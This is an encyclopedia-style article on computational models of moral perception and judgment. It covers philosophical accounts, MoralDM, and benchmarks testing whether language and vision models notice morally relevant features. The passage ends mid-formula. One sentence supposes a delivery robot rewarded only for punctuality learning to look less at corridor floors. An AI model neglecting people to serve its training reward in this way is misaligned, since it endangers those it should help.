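# Computational models of moral perception and moral judgment in artificial agents

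## What a machine must do to judge a situation morally

Computational models of moral perception and moral judgment are precise descriptions, often working programs, of how an agent could notice what matters morally in a situation and reach a verdict about it. Researchers build them to explain how people judge and to design machines that behave acceptably among people. The engineering work is called machine ethics. *Computational Approaches to Morality* (2023), a handbook chapter, traces the field to the empirical science of morality and to philosophical ethics, and finds that most models concern decisions about what to do. Fewer models deal with how people judge one another's acts, because these judgments draw on other difficult abilities, such as reasoning about causes and other minds. By then, researchers had done even less work on moral emotions.

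### A robot in a hospital corridor

Suppose a delivery robot is carrying a drug to a ward where a patient needs it within ten minutes. In a corridor it finds a visitor collapsed against the wall, breathing but not responding. The only other person there is a man on his way to a job interview he has waited months for. He has never met the visitor, but he kneels beside her, phones the employer to say he will not be coming, and stays.

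The robot has four things to do. First, it must notice the morally relevant features of the scene, which are the facts that count for or against an act, such as that the shape on the floor is a person, that she does not respond, and that a patient upstairs is waiting. Philosophers call this moral perception. The color of the visitor's coat is just as visible but morally irrelevant. Second, the robot must see that the relevant features support incompatible acts, which makes the situation a moral conflict. Stopping would help the visitor, but driving on would get the drug to the patient sooner. The robot must consider its options as well as its duties, because much of the conflict disappears if it can summon a nurse while it keeps moving. Third, it must reach a moral judgment, which is a verdict on an act or a person, such as whether it may drive on or whether a doctor who had stepped over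 the visitor would deserve blame. Fourth, it must recognize that the man who stayed acted unusually well. People who witness great goodness often feel an emotion that psychologists call elevation, which tends to make them want to do good themselves. A robot might recognize such goodness without having any feelings.

Each of these abilities can fail while the others work. A robot whose vision system records the visitor as an obstacle 1.7 meters long will steer around her, even if it has good rules about helping people, because nothing in its record triggers those rules. Another robot may recognize her but be unable to compare her need with the patient's. A third may compare their needs sensibly but then treat the kneeling man as another obstacle.

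### Noticing and deciding

Philosophers made this point about people long before engineers encountered the problem in machines. Blum's *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1994) argues that moral philosophy, in focusing on rules, choice and obligation, had neglected perception. Being impartial and deliberating skillfully does an agent little good if she does not see that the situation is a moral one. In Blum's best-known example, quoted at length in Vance and Werner's *Attentional Moral Perception* (2022), John and Joan are seated in a subway car, and a woman stands nearby with two fairly full shopping bags. John is aware of her but pays her little attention, while Joan sees that she is uncomfortable. It has not occurred to John to offer his seat, though he need not hold any false moral belief or have made any error of reasoning.

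Blum used "moral judgment" for the process by which an agent gets from a general rule to a particular case. Psychologists and engineers more often mean the resulting verdict, and computer models produce judgments in this second sense.

Martha Nussbaum gave perception an even larger role. Hole's *Nussbaum on Moral Perception and the Priority of the Particular* examines her description of it as the "ability to discern, acutely and responsively, the salient features of one's particular situation". She argued that a principle has authority only so far as it is correct, and is correct only so far as it gets particular cases right. She also held that no formula covering many different cases can fit all of them closely, and concluded that perception of the particular comes before the principle. She compared the moral agent to a doctor, whose textbooks leave much undecided when a patient has unexpected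 symptoms.

Hole objects that people need some principle to know where to look at all, and that moral education depends on generalizing, as when parents teach a child that stealing is wrong and not merely that taking a particular flower was wrong. Even if perception comes before explicit rules, the objection has some force for machines. A designer who writes no general rules into the hospital robot must still make it give more weight to a person on the floor than to the color of her coat, whether through labeled examples, rewards or the choice of sensors.

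Much experimental work skips the step of noticing which facts matter morally. Barrett's encyclopedia entry *Morality* (2026) explains that participants in studies of moral judgment typically read vignettes, short written cases, and judge what the characters do. The writer of each vignette has already picked out the facts that matter, so a model could answer every such case well and still miss those facts in a situation it had to perceive for itself.

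### Seeing wrongness, or seeing what makes an act wrong

On the contentful reading of moral perception, a person can see or hear moral properties such as wrongness or cruelty. Audi (2015) argues for a view of this kind in *Moral Perception Defended*. He begins by distinguishing the perception of a wrong deed from the perception of its wrongness. A dog can see a stabbing without seeing that it is wrong, just as a person can look at a beautiful painting and miss its beauty.

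Audi holds that a wrong act is always wrong because of some other fact about it, such as its being a lie, a broken promise or a stabbing, and that a person perceives the wrongness by perceiving those facts. On his account, this counts as moral perception because it includes a felt sense of injustice or unfittingness that merges with ordinary seeing and arises without inference. Someone who watches an aid worker give a larger box of food to a smaller family, when every family in line is equally needy, may sense the injustice directly. This sense doesn't have to be a picture of anything, but it does depend on background understanding. To see the slashing of a car's tires as a wrong to its owner, an onlooker has to know whose car it is.

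The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* describes two objections to the view that we can perceive wrongness. Perceiving something seems to require that it affect the perceiver causally, and it is unclear that wrongness causes anything. Wrongness also seems to have no look. Defenders answer the causal objection by comparing wrongness to color. We count as seeing that a chair is brown even if other properties of the chair cause the experience. The objection about looks seems harder for an engineer to answer. Slashed tires, a lie about money and an unfair share of food have no shape or texture in common, so a program meant to find "wrongness" in camera images can learn only the various facts that make acts wrong.

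The attentional reading needs only those facts. Vance and Werner propose that human attention tends to go to morally relevant features, which they call "moral difference-makers", and that shifts in attention can change people's moral judgments and decisions. These features are usually ordinary, non-moral ones, such as a wince of pain. On this account, Joan attends to the discomfort of the woman with the bags and can use it in the rest of her moral thinking, without having to see a moral property as well.

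Vance and Werner collect a good deal of evidence, but its strength varies. Gantman and van Bavel flashed words on a screen for 40 to 50 milliseconds, close to the limit of awareness, and found that people identified moral words such as "victim" faster and more often than matched non-moral words. Recognizing a word is very different from perceiving a scene, though, and other psychologists have disputed what such results show. Garon and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they looked at pictures of everyday dilemmas, such as whether to return a lost wallet. Those who looked at faces more often later gave better justifications for their choices, but this is a correlation, and the causation might run in either direction.

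There is good causal evidence that attention changes choices, at least hurried ones about small sums. The best comes from an experiment by Teoh and colleagues, in which participants accepted or rejected ways of dividing money between themselves and an anonymous partner. If they rejected a division, each person got $50. Participants' generosity depended strongly on whether they looked first at their own payoff or their partner's when they had only 1.5 seconds to decide, but not when they had 10. In some trials, the experimenters randomly chose which payoff participants had to uncover first. This also affected generosity, so the effect cannot come entirely from generous people choosing to look at their partners' payoffs.

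People can also direct their attention in ways that serve their own interests. Hochman and colleagues told participants to report which half of a screen had more dots, but in some trials paid them for naming a particular side regardless of the count. In those trials, people looked less at the gaps that would have shown them they were cheating. A delivery robot rewarded in training only for punctuality could similarly learn to look less at corridor floors.

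Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, accepts most of this but denies that it is enough. Some relevant facts cannot be perceived, such as whether a remark carries a coded racial insult, which depends on history and usage. More seriously, a complete list of non-moral facts does not yield a moral conclusion, so even a perfectly attentive agent needs some other way to judge that an act is wrong. Hutton's example is Tolstoy, who already knew what a guillotine does but gave up his belief that progress could justify executions after he watched one in Paris. Hutton thinks that emotion led Tolstoy to a moral conclusion that attention alone could not provide, and finds no good evidence that perception ever has moral content.

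For a machine, the attentional reading is much the easier one to test. Whether a person is lying on the floor, and whether she responds when spoken to, are matters that observers can settle without first agreeing on a moral theory, so a tester can check a robot's report against the facts. The tester can also change one feature at a time and watch the outcome. Let *p*(*s*) be the share of trials in which the robot calls for help in scene *s*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

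*p*(visitor collapsed) − *p*(visitor tying her shoe) = 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85

*p*(red coat) − *p*(blue coat) = 0.91 − 0.89 = 0.02

where the visitor has collapsed in both of the coat scenes. The robot's behavior then follows the relevant feature and all but ignores the irrelevant one. If a shabby coat in place of a smart one moved the figure by 0.40, something would be badly wrong.

No comparable test exists for the contentful reading. Audi holds that every perception makes some appearance in consciousness, but a program could print "this is wrong" whether it had perceived wrongness, inferred it, or reproduced a phrase that often accompanies pictures of people on floors.

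The attentional test also has limits. Audi recalls the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass an injured man on the road. He observes that they may have lacked moral perception, or may have seen well enough but had other motives. Similarly, a robot that drives past the visitor may have missed her or may have ranked the drug higher, so a tester has to ask what is in the scene separately from what to do about it. Someone must also decide which features belong on the list. Vance and Werner stay neutral on that, noting that almost anything can matter in the right setting. For example, redness is irrelevant in a coat but highly relevant in a traffic light that a driver ran.

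### Marr's levels of analysis

To build a machine that judges situations morally, a designer has to specify exactly what goes into it and what should come out. The usual framework for this comes from the study of vision. Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register. The same levels apply to the robot.

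| Level | Cash register | Hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Computational theory: what the device computes, and why that is the right thing to compute | Addition, because addition fits our sense of how prices should combine | A verdict on each available act, given the relevant features, with an argument that these verdicts are appropriate |
| Representation and algorithm: how it does so | Arabic numerals, added from the right with carrying | A coding of the scene, such as "person, unresponsive", and a procedure that turns it into a verdict |
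| Hardware | Gears or transistors | Cameras, processors, wheels |

Marr observed that every way of representing information makes some of it explicit and pushes the rest into the background. For example, it is easy to see that a number is a power of ten when it is written as 100, but hard when it is written in binary as 1100100. The same is true in moral perception. A machine might represent the same object as "obstacle, 1.7 meters" or "unresponsive person", but only the second description gives the morally relevant fact in a form an algorithm can use.

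Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Computational ethics* (2022), want to do for ethics what Marr did for vision. They mainly adopt his demand for an exact transformation from input to output, and rely less on his division into levels. They use "algorithm" broadly enough to include systems that learn from data. One reason for their approach is that once vision was described in these terms, researchers studying machine vision and human vision began to learn from each other. They also complain that many theories of moral psychology are too loose to program, since they predict only that people will choose one option more often in some circumstances than in others.

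Writing an algorithm exposes choices that a verbal theory can leave vague. Awad and colleagues take kidney exchange as an example. The instruction "arrange as many transplants as possible" is incomplete, because two plans can arrange the same number. If one plan saves patients A and B and another saves A and C, someone has to give the program a further reason to prefer B or C.

The analogy with vision weakens at Marr's top level. For a cash register, a few constraints that everyone accepts, such as that buying nothing costs nothing and that the order of the goods does not affect the total, define addition uniquely. Ethics has at least one such constraint, which Awad and colleagues stress: cases with the same relevant features should get the same verdict. This rules out a robot that helps only visitors in smart coats, but a robot that always stops and one that never does both satisfy it.

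### Predicting people and judging well

One way to fill the gap is to define the right output as the judgment people would make. This aim is descriptive, whereas the normative aim is to reach verdicts that are in fact correct. Barrett points out that the word "morality" is also used in both senses, to refer to what is good or bad or to what people consider good or bad. Cognitive scientists have mostly studied the second.

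A model can predict people's moral judgments accurately and still judge badly. The commission that Germany set up in 2016 on the ethics of self-driving vehicles prohibited any use of victims' ages in deciding whom to save, but surveys have found that the public is generally willing to spare the young over the old. Suppose that the public would spare the younger person in 80 of 100 invented choices between two potential victims who differ only in age. A model that always spares the younger person would predict the public's choice correctly in 80 cases, but all 100 of its decisions would break the commission's rule. A model that flips a coin would comply with the rule but match the public only about half the time. The commission may have been wrong, but greater predictive accuracy could not show that.

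If the hospital staff in the training recordings usually hurry past visitors who look homeless, a model trained on them will accurately predict what the staff do and repeat their neglect. A machine can also reach an acceptable verdict for reasons unrelated to what makes it acceptable.

Data about people can still be useful to someone with normative aims. Awad and colleagues describe work on kidney allocation in which researchers first ask the public which features of a patient should count, such as urgency, and which should not, such as race. The researchers then estimate how much weight people give to the relevant features from many choices between pairs of patients, and can adjust the result toward what unbiased participants would choose. Awad and colleagues also propose testing formal principles against measured intuitions about cases and, when the two conflict, revising whichever seems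 less defensible. This procedure is sensible, but it leaves open who decides which to revise, and Awad and colleagues admit that the researchers likely to dominate the field come mostly from rich Western countries.

### Materials for building and testing

Designers have several ways to make a machine judge a scene morally. The oldest systems use logic to apply hand-written rules, such as "if a person is unresponsive, call for help". These systems are easy to inspect but give no answer where no rule fits. Probabilistic models estimate the likelihood of things the machine cannot observe directly, such as whether an unresponsive person has fainted or is asleep, and revise those estimates as evidence comes in. A trained neural network contains no explicit moral rules. A training program adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match a set of examples, so the network reproduces whatever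 patterns the examples contain. Language models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text. They can take a description of a scene in ordinary words and answer in text. Vision-language models can also take a photograph or video of the scene.

Many projects also need a vocabulary for morally relevant features. A common choice is moral foundations theory, a contested psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The theory covers acts that people judge wrong even when the acts seem to harm nobody, such as eating a forbidden food.

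Researchers often use the trolley problem as a test case. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both versions provide every relevant fact at the outset, so they test judgment but not perception.

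## Finding the morally relevant features in a written case

Morally relevant features are easier to find in a written case than in a hospital corridor, because a writer has already put the scene into words. A program still has to separate the facts that matter from the ones that don't. For early programs, a person did this and entered the relevant facts in a form the program could reason from.

### Facts entered by hand

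Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues tried to keep this human help to a minimum in MoralDM, which they describe in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (2008). They wanted to reproduce the psychological finding that people treat some values, such as human life, as sacred and often refuse to trade them away even for a better total outcome. In one test case, a convoy of food trucks is heading for a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a second, larger camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants in the original psychological study tended not to redirect the convoy.

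The program could not read the case as the psychologists had written it. The researchers first put it into simplified English, dropping a remark that airplanes were unavailable and stating outright that the order to divert the convoy would cause 100 deaths. A language system then translated the sentences into logic, with some human help. The translation included these facts:

```
(isa order131049 Ordering-CommunicationAct)
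(performedBy order131049 you128898)
(causes-PropSit (chosenItem Sel131949 order131049) save128937)
```

The numbers label particular things in the story. The first line records an act of ordering, the second that "you" would perform it, and the third that choosing it would save lives. The system inferred some facts itself, such as that the alternative to giving the order was to do nothing. But by then the story contained hardly anything irrelevant, and MoralDM recognized sacred values by applying fixed rules to a list the researchers had stored.

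The program then compared the outcomes. Counting each life saved as +1 and each death as −1, it gave diverting the convoy a score of 1,000 − 100 = 900, and doing nothing a score of −900. People pay less attention to numbers when a sacred value is at stake. MoralDM imitated this by treating two scores *A* and *B* as close whenever

|*A* − *B*| ≤ *k* × max(|*A*|, |*B*|)

where *k* lies between 0 and 1 and goes up if a sacred value is involved. Causing a death violates one, so Dehghani and colleagues set *k* to 1 and report that the two scores come out as close. (The printed formula does not give this result, since the difference is 1,800 and the right-hand side is only 900. The working program presumably differed from the description.) When the scores are close and a sacred value is at stake, a rule selects the option that violates no sacred value, so MoralDM left the convoy alone.

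Another part of MoralDM reached the same decision by analogy with cases it had already solved. In one of these, a traffic safety program saves 50 lives a year in one area, and the same money could save 200 in another. MoralDM had decided against moving the money. Its matching procedure gives more weight to how the facts in a case are connected than to what the case is about, so it can match moving the money with diverting the convoy, even though one case is about traffic and the other about famine. It then applies the old decision to the new case. If several old cases are similar enough, MoralDM chooses the option that most of them support. If the analogies and the rules disagree, it follows the rules.

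MoralDM matched the participants' choices in all 8 cases of a first experiment and in 11 of 12 in a second, where the rules alone matched 8 and analogy alone matched 11. The rules failed on a case about Israeli settlements because the program had no information that many Israelis regard the land as sacred. Analogy can fill such gaps by drawing on a similar earlier case, such as one in which a nature preserve was sacred. However, MoralDM compared each new case with every stored one, which becomes impractical when there are many. *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* describes a later extension that uses a model of how people retrieve similar cases from memory.

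Dehghani and colleagues used a general-purpose language system partly to guard against what they called tailorability, the temptation to encode a case in whatever way makes the program succeed. But the system could not translate 8 of the 12 cases in the second experiment, so the researchers encoded those by hand. MoralDM therefore provides almost no evidence that a program can find the relevant facts in a case, though it does provide evidence that rules and analogies can predict some human choices once those facts are encoded.

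### Cases that give the answer away

Language models accept ordinary text, so a tester can ask one to list the morally relevant features of a case, but most published cases make the task too easy. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, call such cases "pre-highlighted". The writer has left out irrelevant details like the weather and the furniture, chosen verbs such as "steal" and "lie" that signal what is wrong, and ended with an explicit dilemma. Readers also assume that a writer mentions only what matters, so even a model with no moral sensitivity could do well by repeating whatever the case mentions.

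Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to see how much this help matters. In the first, they gave 12 published vignettes to six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model listed up to five morally relevant features and gave them weights adding up to 100. It then explained why each feature mattered, recommended an action and named any further information that would help. Members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers picked the best human answer to each vignette. Another 590 people then compared answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

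To turn these choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from the results of pairwise contests. It gives each competitor a number β such that

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

GPT-4o scored 0.33 on identifying morally relevant features, on a scale where the human answers were fixed at zero. This means raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 percent of the time. Three other models also beat the human answers on this task, and no model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks.

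For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 unpublished stories and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language and add irrelevant details. In one of the resulting cases, which never uses the word "neglect", a volunteer named Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. It is a warm day, a train passes and dogs bark. The three children are thin, their clothes have holes, boxes and bags cover the floors, and the children try to hug him. His boss tells him not to mention what he saw to anyone.

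On these cases, three of the six models did significantly worse than the human answers at identifying features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which means it went from winning about 53 percent of comparisons with the human answer to winning about 41 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse at weighing features. There were no significant differences in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, which suggests that the models had more trouble deciding what mattered than reasoning about it.

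The drop is real, but its cause is unclear. Between the two experiments, the researchers changed the stories, removed the loaded language and added irrelevant details. They also collected new human answers. Because those answers set the zero point for scoring, a better set would lower every model's score even if the models had not changed. The researchers would have had to give the models the same stories with and without the irrelevant details to find out whether those details caused the drop.

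It is also unclear how well the raters could recognize a good list of features. They preferred professional philosophers' answers no more often than the public's, perhaps because philosophers are no better at this task or because untrained raters cannot see the difference. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that the style of an answer may also have influenced the raters. The human answers were hand-picked, so the experiments compare models with people at close to their best.

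### Unrelated emotional text

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) made the kind of controlled comparison that the earlier study lacked, but they measured verdicts rather than lists of features. They put a short, unrelated story in front of each case and left the case itself unchanged. They drew on psychological experiments, some of them disputed, in which pleasant smells made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful.

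The researchers chose ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant stories, and rewrote them so that everything happened to "you". In a pleasant story, you have a picnic with someone you love. In an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, since these could excuse someone from ordinary duties. They also collected 30 images for a parallel test, where the effects were similar but weaker.

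In one test, models chose between two acts in 687 clear-cut cases, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. In another, they judged 500 everyday acts as good, acceptable or wrong. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so Shaw and colleagues could measure how far a story moved a model toward one answer even when its choice stayed the same. The table gives average probabilities in percent.

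| Model | Choosing the rule-following act: no story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story | Judging an act "wrong": no story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2 | 75.1 | 66.0 | 44.2 | 51.7 | 75.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.5 | 97.8 | 95.5 | 51.3 | 46.7 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.3 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 56.2 | 43.1 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 98.6 | 55.0 | 61.2 | 86.5 |

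The paper's headline result is that distractors can shift moral judgments by 30 percent or more. In the clear-cut choices, only Llama shifted that much, and most of its drop had little to do with emotion. Its score fell 21 points after a neutral story, such as one about brushing out a complicated hairdo, and only 9 points further after the unpleasant ones. The other three models' scores hardly changed.

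The effect on judging other people's acts is much stronger. All four models were far more likely to call an act wrong after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one, and Gemma called almost every act wrong. Even for GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four, the share of acts called wrong rose from 61 to 87 percent. A model that calls so many acts wrong largely fails to distinguish good acts from bad ones, whatever features it may have detected.

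Some of these results may be due to how the models understood the task. In the test of everyday acts, Shaw and colleagues put the story in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. Developers often use the system prompt to give a model a character to play, so a model might take the story as a cue to answer like someone who has just had a horrible experience. In the clear-cut cases, the models had to say what they "would" do after the events in the story. When Qwen3 reasoned in writing before it answered, it speculated that the person might be in a bad mood because of an untidy roommate. It seems to have been predicting what such a person would do, not judging what they should do. Either way, a model that gives moral advice like this is unreliable.

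Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not consistently help, and neither did letting Qwen3 reason first. Using a larger model helped in some cases. Unpleasant stories moved the clear-cut choices by only about 1.5 points in the largest Qwen model tested, but the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model still fell from 99 to 88 percent.

For a third test, Shaw and colleagues used 250 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Distractors again shifted the verdicts, by as much as 28 points on average for one model, but in no consistent direction. The models also generated explanations for their verdicts, which a classifier scored for the five concerns of moral foundations theory. These scores typically changed by less than 2 percent, so the explanations seem to have covered much the same kinds of moral concern even as the verdicts changed. But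 the categories are broad, and an explanation could switch from one person's suffering to another's and still count as being about care.

### Testing whether the list stays the same

The most optimistic evidence comes from *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* by Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), several of whom also co-wrote the pessimistic 2025 study. They wanted a test that needs no human answers and no judge. Human answers are expensive, and AI now writes many of the responses to online surveys. A language model could act as the judge only if it already had the ability under test.

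They used invariance testing, a method from software engineering in which a tester changes something that should make no difference and checks that the output stays the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted it for language programs and paired it with the directional test, in which the tester changes something that should make a difference and checks that the output changes in the right direction. Neither test requires knowing the correct answer. For the hospital robot, the change of coat color was an invariance test and the tied shoe was a directional test.

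The MORPH-1K benchmark contains 1,000 vignettes written by GPT-5.4. To get a wide range of cases, the researchers combined the positive and negative sides of the five moral foundations, such as loyalty and betrayal, into 50 types of moral content. They set each type in four areas of life, from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. The model wrote 4,532 vignettes, and the researchers selected about five for each combination of content and setting, favoring those whose vocabulary expressed the intended concerns most clearly.

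In one vignette, the Patel family meets every New Year to read a letter from its eldest member and divide up the care of aging relatives. Anika wants to skip the tradition and pay an agency to provide the care. Her father says the tradition holds the family together, but she thinks it pushes the same women into unpaid work.

The researchers made three kinds of irrelevant addition:

- One of Shaw and colleagues' stories, placed before the vignette. Pleasant, neutral and unpleasant stories counted as separate conditions.
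- Extra details within the vignette. In the Patel case, a clock ticks, a spoon taps a glass and Anika turns out to be a nurse.
- An unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot, placed before the question. One was about how to illustrate a scene from the Bible.

Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then listed the morally relevant features of each vignette with and without the additions. Each model answered three times per version, and the researchers merged the three lists and removed duplicates.

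Two lists can express the same features in different words, so the researchers compared them by meaning, using an embedding. This is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. The embeddings in MORPH-1K have 4,096 numbers each. The usual measure of how close two embeddings **a** and **b** are is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

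cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean greater similarity. For example, the two-number vectors **a** = (3, 4) and **b** = (4, 3) have a similarity of (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96.

To compare two lists, the researchers matched each feature with the most similar one in the other list and averaged the similarities. In an invented example, a model lists two features for the original Patel case and three for the version with extra details.

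| | Unpaid work falls on the same women | The tradition unites the family |
|---|---|---|
| Women carry an unfair burden | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| The family values its ritual | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Anika is a nurse | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The features on the original list have best matches of 0.90 and 0.86 on the new list, which average 0.88. In the other direction, the nurse's best match is only 0.60, so the average drops to (0.90 + 0.86 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.79. The researchers calculated both averages because an extra feature lowers only the second, while a missing feature lowers the first.

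Even unrelated texts have some similarity, so the researchers measured a baseline for each model. They paired 500 vignettes with others that had different content and settings, and measured how similar the resulting lists were. These baselines ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. The scores for the same vignette with and without additions averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model, and every model stayed at least about 0.16 above its baseline. A much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, scored at or below the average baseline in several conditions, so the measure can detect a model that performs very badly.

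In 34 of the 40 combinations of model and condition, the additions made a statistically significant difference to the number of features that the models listed. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues think that the models mostly divided the same moral content into more or fewer items, but they say that their measure may instead have been too coarse to detect real changes. They report only whether the counts changed, and with 1,000 vignettes, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

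Averaging could easily hide a serious error. If nine of ten listed features match at 0.88 and one irrelevant feature matches at 0.60, the average is still 0.85. A list that omits the burden on women but keeps nine other features would also score well above the floor. Embeddings can also miss moral differences between similar sentences, such as "the ritual treats women fairly" and "the ritual treats women unfairly". In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, a more favorable reanalysis of the MoReBench benchmark, Zhu and Lazar (2026) warn that cosine similarity responds to wording and sentence structure, and they had a language model check their matches.

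Kilov, Guyot and colleagues also do not report how similar two sets of lists are when the vignette is unchanged, which they could have measured by running the original vignettes again. The similarity would be below 1, because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next. If it was 0.86, the additions had almost no effect, but if it was 0.95, their effect was substantial.

Some of the added details may have been relevant, although two experts who checked 30 altered vignettes agreed almost completely that the new details did not matter. Anika's work as a nurse might well matter in a dispute about who should look after elderly relatives, for example because it bears on whether she can judge the agency's quality. A model that listed it would lose points for a reasonable observation.

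Finally, most cases in MORPH-1K point out their morally relevant features, which the same group had criticized in other cases a year earlier. The prompt asked for a clear moral tension, and the Patel vignette ends by asking whether Anika should respect established family structures or revise inherited roles. The extra details did not change that wording. A model could therefore ignore the ticking clock and copy the features from the last sentence. It might still fail to recognize neglect in the home Ethan visits, where no sentence points it out.

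### Stable lists and unstable verdicts

The two 2026 studies measured different things, so it can be true both that irrelevant text changes moral judgments, as one found, and that it leaves the relevant features in place, as the other found. Suppose that a model lists two features of the Patel case, the value of the tradition and the burden on women, weights them 45 and 55, and concludes that Anika may skip the ritual. After an unpleasant story, it lists the same features but weights them 55 and 45, and concludes that she should take part. Its lists would have a similarity of 1 even though its verdict had reversed.

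In the forum posts, verdicts changed but the moral concerns in the explanations barely did, which suggests that this sometimes happens. Changing the case itself can have similar effects. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that retelling a case from another perspective reversed 21 to 27 percent of verdicts.

The studies also used different models. Shaw and colleagues mostly tested small ones and, outside the forum test, had them answer immediately. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues used much stronger models and had them reason at length before answering. Perhaps the stronger models would have given stable verdicts as well. To decide between the explanations, researchers would have to collect features, weights and verdicts from the same models on the same altered cases. The 2025 study already included questions for all three.

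Kilov, Guyot and colleagues also object that their own method would score a model as perfectly stable if it gave the same generic list every time, such as "harm, fairness, autonomy". Their floors partly answer this objection. Such a model would give the same list for unrelated vignettes too, so its floor would also be close to 1, leaving no margin between its stability score and its floor. The eight models had floors of 0.57 to 0.69, which shows that they adapted their lists to the case at least to some extent.

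A model could still fail in a subtler way, by recognizing that a story is about family duties and listing the usual considerations for that topic without registering what happens in this particular family. It would do well on MORPH-1K, because its lists would differ between family stories and office stories but stay the same when an irrelevant detail, such as a ticking clock, was added. Only a directional test would expose this failure, and MORPH-1K has none. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) require a model's verdicts to stay the same while the relevant features do, and to be able to change when those features change. None of the nine leading models they tested met all their conditions in three simulated jobs.

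A tester could do the same for lists of features. In the Patel case, the tester could replace the sentence about women's unpaid work with one saying that everyone takes turns. A sensitive model should then stop listing the unfair burden, but should keep listing it if the tester changes only the clock. The tester would have to check whether that particular feature had disappeared, because average similarity changes too little when one feature in ten is lost to be a good score.

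## Finding the morally relevant features in images and video

A photograph shows a man lying face down on the grass while another man kneels on his back and grips his wrists. It could show an assault, a passerby keeping a confused man from running into traffic, or two friends wrestling. The right moral judgment depends on what the kneeling man intends, whether the other man agreed, and what happened a minute earlier, none of which is visible. A written vignette would usually state these facts in a sentence.

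Besides the grip on the wrists, the photograph shows many details that a vignette would leave out, such as a bicycle, a hedge and the color of everyone's shoes. A judo belt would suggest a game, and a torn shirt would suggest a fight. A machine has to find such clues among many irrelevant details and recognize when the picture doesn't show whether the men are playing or fighting. Video helps by showing what led up to the scene, but the men may have agreed to wrestle before the recording began.

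### Photographs rated by people

Researchers who want to train or test a machine on pictures need to know how people judge those pictures. Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018), in *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, assembled 2,941 photographs for this purpose. They asked 476 online workers to search Flickr and Wikimedia Commons for pictures that illustrated assigned concepts, such as "theft" or "teamwork". They then removed some pictures, including those that showed famous people or contained prominent text.

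Next, 2,716 people rated the photographs on eight scales from 1 to 5. One scale runs from "immoral/blameworthy" to "moral/praiseworthy", and two others measure how pleasant and how exciting the picture is. On the remaining five, people rated how much the picture made them think about each of the five concerns of moral foundations theory. Each photograph received about 35 ratings per scale, from American liberals, conservatives and moderates as well as Australian students.

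Individual raters agreed fairly well about whether a picture was pleasant or moral, but poorly about the five concerns, and least of all about fairness. The averages are much more reliable because individual differences tend to cancel out across 35 people. But an average can hide the ambiguity that makes a picture hard to judge. If half the raters take the men on the grass for an assault and answer 1, and the other half take them for a rescue and answer 5, the average is 3, the same as for a photograph of an empty chair that everyone rates 3. Crone and colleagues collected extra ratings for pictures that divided people, which makes the average more precise but does not settle what the picture shows.

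The photographs are probably easier than ordinary scenes because of how the workers found them. Someone searching for a picture of theft will tend to choose one in which the theft is obvious, much as the writer of a vignette chooses the word "steal".

### Placing pictures by their moral content

CLIP, a widely used image-text model, has one neural network that turns a picture into an embedding and another that turns a caption into an embedding of the same length, so cosine similarity can measure how well the two match. Training on many captioned pictures minimizes a loss, a number that falls as each picture becomes more similar to its own caption than to the captions of other pictures. This places pictures and captions in a single space, where a photograph of a nurse bandaging a hand lies close to the words "a nurse bandages a hand". The photograph also tends to lie close to other hospital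 scenes, including ones in which a nurse ignores a patient.

Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025), in *MoralCLIP*, changed the objective so that moral content also affects where things go. Every picture and caption in their training data has a set of labels, which are the five concerns in a positive or negative form, such as care or harm. They measure the overlap between two sets of labels *A* and *B* as

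*m* = 2 × (number of labels in both sets) / (number of labels in either set) − 1

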